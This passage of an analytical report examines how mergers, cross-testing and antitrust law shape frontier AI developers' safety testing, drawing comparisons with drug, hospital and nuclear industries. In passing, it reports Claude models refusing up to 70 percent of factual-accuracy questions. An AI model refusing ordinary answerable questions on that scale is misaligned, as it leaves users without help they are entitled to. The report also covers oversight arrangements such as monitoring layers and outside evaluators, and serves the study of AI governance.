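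Having several developers also puts pressure on each to match the others. Critics can judge OpenAI's arrangement against Anthropic's broader one with METR, and Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's. A merger could give evaluators more time with each remaining developer but remove some of the pressure on that developer to let them in.

The arrangement also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The risk of losing a job may deter employees more when there are few other frontier developers to work for.

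### Compulsory audits and public money

A law could prevent developers from refusing evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that changing this would require legal mandates, including rules on how extensive the evaluations must be. Without such rules, a developer could satisfy the law with the same four-day test. Illinois's provision for independent audits is a step in this direction, but an auditor can check whether a company followed its written policy without testing any models.

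Gujarat's audits were already compulsory before the experiment, yet most of the polluting plants got clean reports. The improvement came after the plants lost control over who audited them and what they paid. Under a similar system for AI, each developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. In the earlier example, a merged company that brought in $4 million could no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract, because the company's payment would go to the fund regardless of who did the work.

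Random assignment would be harder with five developers than with hundreds of factories. If only three evaluators were qualified to test for a particular danger, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the same one the next year, and could still gain from staying on good terms with all three. In so small a field, many people are also friends or former colleagues. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The public body would therefore need enough expertise to repeat some of the tests itself, as the inspectors in Gujarat did.

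Public funding without compulsory access would do less, because a grant can't give evaluators more time with an unreleased model than the developer allows. The European contract gives SecureBio three years of work that no developer can cancel, and it pays for tests that evaluators can also run on open-weight models. But an evaluator that depends on one government still has a single powerful customer, and may lose its funding when that government's priorities change. METR spreads this risk by drawing on foundations, individual donors and public bodies, and METR's growth since 2025 suggests that money is no longer its main constraint.

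## Testing together without merging, and competition law

Rival developers can get much of a merger's savings in testing by sharing their tests. In the earlier example of overlapping test suites, the two developers together spent 28 units. If they stay separate but pool their suites, they spend 13 units building the 13 distinct tests and 10.4 running them on all eight models, or 23.4 in total. Each model then undergoes 13 tests instead of ten. The merged company that combined its suites spent 3.9 units less, but only because it had three fewer models to test.

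Developers can exchange results, test each other's models, use a common evaluator, or agree to slow down so that everyone has more time to test. An agreement to slow down is the hardest of these to reconcile with competition law because, unlike the others, it limits each company's freedom to decide what to sell and when.

### What developers have tried

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could finish its tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Claude or better overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models avoided making false claims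 in its tests of factual accuracy by refusing to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

The companies used models that were already public, so the exercise gave those models a second, independent test but came too late to affect their release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

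In September 2026, xAI's head, Elon Musk, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If all five American developers did so, five teams would test each model instead of one. By the earlier formula for independent teams, the chance of finding a given fault would rise from 0.40 to 0.92. A merger that left four teams would lower it to 0.87. Without cross-testing, the same merger would not change the chance of finding a fault in the other developers' models. Cooperation on testing therefore makes each separate developer more valuable. However, cross-testing takes 25 rounds of testing instead of five, and companies that depend on each other's verdicts may judge each other leniently, as Vipra and Korinek warned.

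Developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information. It has published very little about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell whether a fault found at OpenAI has ever led Google to fix the same one.

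All five American frontier developers or their parent companies, along with Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of how models behave, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor that also checks it, and a board committee that reviews the audits. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, but the Accord has no enforcement mechanism.

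The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these steps requires the companies to share tests or results with each other. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

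Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something closer to joint testing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they intended to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

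The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its planners had not decided whether it should also run tests. Some wanted to add to the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts within the industry about the centre's expertise and funding. If SAFA did run tests, it could build each test once for all its members and keep each member's secrets from the others, but it would be assessing its own founders. There has been no clear sign of a launch since September, so SAFA may still be only a plan.

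In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They pledged to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

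### When sharing pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat skimping on safety as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes that it gains by not doing so. The paper identifies five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- it trusts the others to cooperate;
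- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates;
- it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- it gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation;
- it suffers if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to share their unpublished tests. If both share, each gains 10. If only one shares, it loses 4, because its rival can train on the tests. The rival gains 8, which is less than 10 because it can expect no more tests in future. If neither shares, both get 0. A developer that expects its rival to share with probability p should share if

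10p − 4(1 − p) > 8p,

so it has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival. Raising the 10 to 12, cutting the loss from 4 to 2, cutting the 8 to 6, or replacing the 0 with a loss of 2 would each lower the required confidence to one half.

Developers can build trust more easily for joint testing than for a joint slowdown. A developer can check whether a promised test suite has arrived, but it can't easily see how fast a rival is training its next model. Even in joint testing, though, it can't see whether the rival held back its best tests.

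The gain from sharing is largest for the unpublished tests that companies build themselves, because outside suppliers already spread the cost of the others.

A developer takes the most risk when it gives a rival access to an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic limited this risk in 2025 by testing public models, which may have helped them agree. A shared evaluator can also limit it, especially in a secure environment like the one AVERI used to test Gemini.

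Companies are also more tempted to exploit a partner when they test each other's models, because a company that finds a fault in a rival's model could use it to win customers. The two companies could agree in advance to publish their findings together.

Not cooperating can be harmful because one company's failure can hurt the whole industry. The FTC is investigating several AI companies at once over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Irregular's error affected more than one developer.

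A merger can make agreement easier because it leaves each developer with fewer rivals to trust. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 66 percent with four rivals and 73 percent with three.

### Why cooperation can break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A court first has to decide whether there was an agreement, and a developer that delays its own model without consulting anyone has not made one. OpenAI goes further in its charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it, and that the two might then have an unlawful agreement to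 restrict output.

If there is an agreement, courts condemn it outright when it fixes prices or divides markets. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause in development is risky because it looks like a restriction of output, one of the classic offences under the Act.

A court might not count safety as a benefit of joint testing. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, cites the case as a reason officials arguably can't offset a loss of competition with a gain in safety. Developers would have a stronger case if they could also show that joint testing makes their products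 better or cheaper.

Exchanging information can also raise competition-law concerns if it helps rivals coordinate. When a developer tells a rival that its unreleased model has failed a test, the rival learns of a danger that its own model may share. The rival also learns that the developer's launch will probably be delayed, and may relax its own schedule in response. The developer could reduce this problem by describing the fault without saying which model has it.

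Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that sharing information about specific threats, faults and defences is close to the cybersecurity cooperation that officials already accept, while discussing capabilities, release dates and the pace of development is riskier. The ratings below are based on that distinction and Felstead's analysis. They are rough because legality depends on the details of each agreement.

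| Form of cooperation | Example | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test suite | Two developers pool their unpublished tests | Low if other developers can use it too |
| Exchange of results | One developer warns others of a way past its safeguards | Low for technical faults, higher if it reveals launch plans |
| Testing each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Low for public models, less certain before release |
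| Common evaluator | SAFA, if it runs tests | Low for testing, higher if it can hold up a rival's release |
| Agreed limit on speed | A joint pause after a failed test | High |

Two teams inside a merged company can exchange all of this freely, because competition law doesn't treat an agreement within one company as a conspiracy. But the merger would first have to pass regulatory review, and regulators would probably presume that combining two of the five American developers would harm competition.

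### Exemptions and guidance

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as partial.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the FTC could issue guidelines that favour safety research. Developers could ask the department for a business review, an opinion on a specific plan.

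The DOJ and FTC withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026) says they asked for advice on new ones in February 2026. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, reports that the comment period closed in May and no replacement followed. In one submission, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a market-share threshold of 25 percent for research cooperation. If five developers had equal market shares, any two of them would have a combined 40 percent, so a safe harbour with that ceiling would not cover them.

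Officials have been wary but not hostile. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor that his team was monitoring cooperation between AI companies but was open to creative solutions (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). His successor, Stanley Woodward, said in September that the administration might update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with concerns and that none had asked.

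Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a narrow one, whereas OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need one. Lehane pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill with antitrust exceptions for safety cooperation. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

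Lehane's view is more convincing for testing than for speed. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would probably reassure developers who want to pool tests, though it would not stop a private company or a state from suing them.

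In Europe, officials don't need to prove a formal agreement to establish a breach of competition law. The acting head of the European Commission's competition department said in March 2026 that an exchange of information could be enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The remark was about pricing algorithms, but the same principle could apply to developers who tell each other their release plans. European rules are more favorable to joint research. According to a passage Felstead quotes from them, such research is expected to produce the most progress when partners contribute complementary skills, as two testing teams with different methods would.

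### Who writes the tests

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from newcomers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the leading developers' plans "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

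They have reason to worry even if the leading developers are sincere about safety. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its rivals' models pass it, as aicentral points out. Leading developers will naturally write standards around what they already do, which costs them little, while an entrant may have to build a comparable testing programme from nothing. In the earlier model of entry, a slightly higher testing requirement drove out one firm and reduced total testing. A standard might also require developers to monitor how people use a model, which a company that sells access can do but an open-weight developer can't.

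SAFA's planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first assessments, and to include them later if their models became capable enough. This would spare small entrants the cost of assessment, but 李 reports concern within the industry that open-weight developers would have little say in the rules. FINRA generally needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, before it changes its rules, so a small broker can take its objections to the commission rather than only to its larger competitors. SAFA, as planned, would have no such regulator above it.

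Cohere has since signed the Paris call, promising to develop common standards, so Gomez seems to object mainly to who writes them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes further and rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should take responsibility for its own products. That approach works better for harms that drive away a company's customers than for harms to bystanders.

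Common tests can also leave every developer with the same blind spot. Felstead expects joint testing to help developers avoid blind spots that only one of them has, and it should when teams with different methods examine the same model. But if developers all adopt the same test suite and stop building their own, they will all miss whatever it misses. They may also train their models to do well on it, which would make good scores less informative.

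Developers can limit this by sharing some tests and keeping others private. In the pooling example, the two developers together save 4.6 units. Each could spend 1.4 units to build one new private test and run it on its own four models. Each model would then undergo 14 tests, and the industry would have 15 distinct tests instead of 13. Total spending would be 26.2 units, still less than the 28 they spent when they shared nothing.

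## What mergers, splits and reorganisations did, in AI and in other industries

No one has published figures for how much safety testing a frontier developer did before and after a merger. The AI cases mostly show who moved where and what the companies later disclosed. In drug development, hospital care and nuclear power, researchers could measure what changed because they had records of the same project or plant before and after it changed owners.

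### Combinations and splits among AI developers

In April 2023, Google merged its Google Brain laboratory with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Google already owned both, so the number of independent developers stayed the same. Both laboratories had published research on AI safety, but neither had regularly reported tests for dangerous abilities, as developers now do in system cards. Google DeepMind published its first framework for such dangers in May 2024, and the AI Safety Index of July 2026 ranked it third of nine companies.

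The merger may have contributed nothing to the large increase in disclosed testing that followed it. The leading developers were all expanding their testing in those years, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks in 2023 without merging with anyone. There are no public figures for how many people tested models at either laboratory before 2023.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and paid to license its models, without buying the company. Inflection continued as a smaller business. In July 2023, Inflection, Microsoft and five other companies had promised the White House that their models would be tested internally and externally before release. Inflection's promise still stood, but most of the people who could have kept it now worked at Microsoft. The UK's competition authority treated the hiring as a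 merger and cleared it on competition grounds. There are no before-and-after figures for testing in this case either, and it is unclear how many of the people who moved had tested models.

SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026. Elon Musk already ran both companies, and SpaceX built no frontier models, so there was no second testing team to combine with xAI's or to cut. The safety index's reviewers looked at evidence up to June 3, a few months after the purchase, and gave xAI a D- for assessing risks. That grade mostly reflects what xAI had built and disclosed before the purchase, so it can't show whether SpaceX has since paid for more testers.

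A group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left to found Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI lost some of its safety researchers, but Anthropic now has the highest score on the safety index. Nobody knows how much testing OpenAI would have done if the founders had stayed.

Under the earlier detection formula, a second team adds most when both teams examine the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish tests of each other's models until the summer of 2025, about four years after the split. By then, Anthropic had developed its own models, which also needed testing, and OpenAI had another rival to race against.

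Safety staff have kept moving between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, left for Anthropic in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic that August and left six months later for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to run OpenAI's Preparedness team.

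Staff moves like these spread knowledge of what works, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. But two teams that keep exchanging members probably come to share more blind spots.

### A reorganisation inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The company then denied the report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

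The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that arrangement is not in dispute. The remaining disagreement is over whether three groups reporting to the same person still count as a team.

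TNW found no sign that anyone had lost their job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, a narrower job than the one he was hired for. OpenAI's testing capacity barely changed if everyone else also stayed and kept testing, but it fell if some of them now spend half their time on product work. An outsider would see the same organisation chart in both cases.

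The new structure could make testing better or worse even if the staff stay the same. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, whereas testers who work alongside the engineers can get a fault fixed quickly. But specialists in separate groups may miss a danger that involves more than one field, such as an AI agent that breaks into a laboratory's network to get biological data. They may also find it harder to object to a release if they report to the managers who want it.

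Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports a string of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year.

Staff who are transferred in a reorganisation may later leave the company, as Joshua Achiam did. He led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone and was not mainly a testing team. OpenAI disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" but had left OpenAI by August. A staff count taken just after the transfer would still have included all seven employees.

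Testing continued after July. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August because of the model's hacking abilities, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra describes many tests. But much of that testing capacity was in place before the reorganisation, so Astra is weak evidence of the long-term effect. The next few system cards would be better evidence, especially if OpenAI also said how many people worked on each type of risk. Without those staffing figures, outsiders can't tell whether testing capacity was moved or cut, even at a company that publishes hundreds of pages about its tests. After a merger, they would have two incomplete sets of records to reconcile.

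### Drug mergers and research

Drug companies, like frontier AI developers, spend heavily on research before they know whether a product will work. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, studied mergers between drug companies in Europe. They matched the merging companies and their rivals with similar companies unaffected by a merger, and compared how each group's patenting changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends, but no such comparison exists for Google's 2023 merger.

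A later review by two of the same economists, *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), reports that patenting fell by more than 40 percent at the merging companies and by 25 percent at their rivals within four years of a merger. The decline came mainly from technologies in which both merging companies had previously held patents. In an earlier article of theirs, quoted by Fierce Pharma, rivals' research spending also fell.

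Surprisingly, rivals in the drug data invested less after a merger. One model that Haucap and Stiebale describe, by Motta and Tarantino, predicts that rivals will invest more because they pick up customers from the merged company. Haucap and colleagues can reproduce the drop in their own models when an industry is research-intensive. In such an industry, much of the reward for a better product is business taken from competitors, and a merger leaves fewer competitors to take it from. This is similar to the bank example, but here the effect reaches developers that took no part in the merger.

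Suppose that two of five equal developers merged and the same percentages applied to their research on new ways of testing. The merged company would do 60 percent of what its two predecessors did, and each of the other three would do 75 percent of what it did before. The total would be

(2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.75) / 5 = 0.69

of its earlier level. The three independent companies would account for nearly half of the loss. Together they would do less research than before by 0.75 of one company's output, compared with 0.80 at the merged company.

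A loss like this could be missed by looking only at spending. In another study of drug mergers that Haucap and Stiebale review, Ornaghi found that the merging companies' patenting fell by more than 25 percent while their research spending fell by only about 6 percent, so they got at least a fifth fewer patents per research dollar. A merged AI developer could likewise report a nearly unchanged testing budget while producing far fewer new tests.

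Other studies find that mergers increase research. The economics consultancy NERA (2023) associates mergers with $9 billion to $14 billion a year of extra research spending in research-intensive American industries, and with 1,430 to 3,035 extra patent applications a year. It also tested statistically whether merger activity predicts later research, and concluded that the effect runs largely from mergers to research. But a company that expects to grow may buy others first and expand its laboratories afterwards, and it is hard to distinguish that from mergers causing more research with such a test.

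The type of merger probably explains part of the disagreement. Haucap and Stiebale point out that several of the favourable studies mix mergers between rivals with mergers between suppliers and customers, or between companies in unrelated industries. Evidence on mergers between rivals alone is mostly unfavourable. For example, a change in American law in 2000 exempted many smaller mergers from notification, and Morzenti found that the newly exempt mergers reduced patenting by 30 percent.

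Drug mergers did the most damage where companies did intensive research on similar technology, as frontier developers do. The main difference is that drug trials are compulsory. A frontier developer can cut both research and testing, whereas a merged drug company can abandon research but can't sell a new drug on weaker evidence than before, because regulators require the same trials from every company. The drug-merger studies therefore measure the search for new products, not how carefully companies tested the ones they sold.

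### Purchases that end a project

A company sometimes buys a rival's project to stop it. In 2013, Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug, bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and never developed it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this pattern in 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They called a purchase "overlapping" if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. Other companies bought about 22 percent of the projects, and nearly a quarter of those purchases were overlapping.

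In an average year, about 20 percent of drug projects showed some sign of development, such as a new trial or patent application. After a project was bought, that chance was 3.7 percentage points lower if the project overlapped with the buyer's products than if it didn't. Cunningham and colleagues also compared each project with its own earlier record and found that overlap reduced development by 23.4 percent. Most of this reduction came from projects that stopped immediately and permanently. The effect was concentrated among buyers that had few competitors or many years left on their own patents, because they had the most to lose from a new drug.

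The result held even for companies with only one project, so buyers keeping the best projects and dropping the rest doesn't seem to explain it. Buyers also don't seem to have wanted the researchers more than the drug, since only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive afterwards. The paper conservatively estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions".

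If the same share applied to the frontier developer with thirty testers in the earlier example, about seven would end up working for the buyer. More staff may keep their jobs in AI deals, since developers often make deals to get another company's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. But a buyer that wants model builders may not want testers who duplicate the work of its own.

The overlap result applies indirectly to testing. A frontier developer that buys a close rival has reason to drop one line of models, because the two lines compete for the same customers. Tests of the dropped line then stop, but they are no longer needed. It would be more worrying if a developer bought a testing company whose methods make the developer's models look bad, because it could shelve the methods and keep selling the models. The drug data have no equivalent, because a drug whose trials stop does not reach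 patients.

Cunningham and colleagues could do this study only because a commercial database recorded each project's progress regardless of who owned it. But companies had reported ending just 14 percent of the projects, far below the discontinuation rates of over 80 percent found in other research, so the economists had to infer most endings from a lack of reported progress. No comparable database tracks AI safety tests across changes of ownership. With one, researchers could look for tests that stopped appearing after a merger.

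### From five companies to three

The hard disk drive industry is closer to frontier AI in number of companies than drug development, which involves thousands, because mergers and exits left only a handful of drive makers. Haucap and Stiebale describe a study in which Igami and Uetake fitted a model to that industry's data from 1996 to 2016. The incentive to innovate rose steeply with the first few competitors and then levelled off. In their simulations, losing a competitor never increased innovation, and a rule that blocked mergers once three or fewer companies remained struck about the right balance for society.

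By that reasoning, a merger that takes the number of frontier developers from five to four might do little harm to research on testing, while one that takes it from three to two would do much more harm. In Gan's racing model, by contrast, going from five to four changes nothing, and going from three to two brings most of the benefit. Both can be true, because Gan's benefit comes from slower development, while the hard disk result is about the incentive to invent.

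Bennato and colleagues studied the same industry directly and found that innovation rose after the number of hard disk makers fell from five to three, although the results were mixed for some of the companies involved. The two studies disagree, and both cover only one industry, so neither is a firm guide to what five AI developers would do. Haucap and Stiebale think that authorities should often worry about mergers even when more than three companies remain, particularly if the merging companies are large.

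Competition may also affect which research companies choose. Bryan and colleagues found that during the Covid-19 pandemic, competition pushed drug researchers towards quicker but less promising projects. An AI developer with a seven-week lead may prefer automated tests that finish in a weekend to a months-long trial with human participants. A merger that eased the competitive pressure could give developers time for slower tests.

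### Conditions on a merger

Regulators can approve a merger on condition that the companies give up some of their research capacity. The European Commission let General Electric buy Alstom's gas turbine business in 2015 on condition that it sold some of Alstom's turbine technology and two test facilities to another company, and transferred a large number of research engineers with them. In 2017, it required Dow and DuPont to give up almost all of DuPont's worldwide research organisation as a condition of their merger. Haucap and Stiebale list both among cases in which the Commission feared that a merger would reduce innovation.

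A similar condition could keep an AI testing team together by transferring it, with its unpublished tests, to another developer or an outside evaluator. The team would also need access to models, since testers can usually do less after they leave a developer. When Meta bought Kustomer, a maker of customer-service software, it promised the Commission that Kustomer's competitors would have free access to Meta's messaging services for ten years. A merged AI developer could similarly promise evaluators a minimum number of weeks with each new model.

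These conditions protected competition, so a regulator that wanted to impose a condition on safety testing might first have to show that developers compete on safety. It would also have to enforce the condition for years, while the useful tests change every few months.

### Hospitals

Hospital mergers give more direct evidence about quality, because hospitals treat patients before and after a merger and American authorities publish measures of the quality of that care. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 hospitals that changed owners between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that did not. The study covered two or three years before each purchase and three or four years after it.

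The first four rows of the table give their third-year results. The other rows come from *Hospital Mergers, Hospital Choice, and Care Quality for Pregnant Enrollees in Medicaid*, which covers 527,499 births under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Measure | Change after merger | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' experience | −0.17 standard deviations | −0.26 to −0.07 |
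| Following recommended procedures | +0.22 standard deviations | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Readmission within 30 days | −0.10 percentage points | −0.53 to 0.34 |
| Death within 30 days | −0.03 percentage points | −0.20 to 0.14 |
| Births in a hospital with neonatal intensive care | −7.9 percentage points | −11.2 to −4.6 |
| Injury to the mother, delivery without instruments | +0.4 percentage points | 0.2 to 0.6 |

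The fall in patient-experience scores would take an average hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Almost all of the improvement in following procedures happened before the hospitals changed hands, so Beaulieu and colleagues call it inconclusive as evidence that merging helped. AI developers' testing was also growing before any merger, so later growth could easily be mistaken for an effect of merging.

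A finding of "no significant change" in deaths doesn't rule out a real change. The average acquired hospital admitted about 3,000 Medicare patients a year, so the confidence interval runs from about six fewer deaths a year at such a hospital to four more. In the study of births, only about one admission in 10,000 ended in death before the mergers, so even half a million births include too few deaths to detect a modest change. This problem would be far worse with AI catastrophes, and researchers would have to judge a merger by lesser faults and near misses.

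Results for deaths also differ between studies. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) found that deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at 172 merged rural hospitals than at 266 that stayed independent. A small rural hospital may have more to gain from a larger partner's expertise. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) still described the evidence on quality as mixed.

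Who the buyer is seems to matter. In the study by Beaulieu and colleagues, buyers that had scored badly accounted for most of the decline in patients' experience. This probably applies to AI too, since the buyer's managers decide which tests survive. A merger is less worrying when the buyer has a C+ for assessing risks than when it has a D-.

Hospital markets are local, unlike the market for AI models. After a merger, mothers in the affected counties travelled half a mile further on average, and a patient with an emergency can't choose a hospital 300 miles away. An AI customer can switch to a developer on another continent, so a merger between two of five developers leaves customers with more alternatives than patients have when the only two hospitals in a town merge. But a badly tested model can harm people everywhere, while a hospital's mistakes harm its own patients.

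### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest of these industries to frontier AI in that a single failure can harm many people who never bought the product. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. Most utilities had owned one or two reactors, but after the sales three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity.

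Critics feared that the nuclear plants' new owners would neglect safety to keep them running. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reactors did run more. Their operating performance rose 10 percent, mainly because shutdowns were shorter. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures.

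One explanation is that improving safety also raised profits. A plant earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so an owner who sells at market prices has good reason to prevent the faults that cause one. Some AI faults can also reduce the developer's revenue, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. But a developer can keep earning money from a model that is good at designing pathogens until somebody misuses it.

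The studies can't separate the effect of consolidation from the effects of the other changes, because the sales that put reactors under companies that ran many of them also ended the regulation of their prices. None of the plants had a major accident, so the records contain only the smaller events that might lead to one.

Nuclear operators also work under controls that frontier developers lack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, and it keeps its own inspectors at every plant, who would see an owner cutting its safety staff. METR's six employees at Anthropic have some of the same inside access, but they are there at the company's invitation and can't stop a release.

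Nuclear plant owners also share liability. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators have also inspected one another's plants through an industry institute. Frontier AI developers have no such common fund. If one developer skips its tests, its rivals may suffer from the scandal, but they don't have to help pay for the damage.
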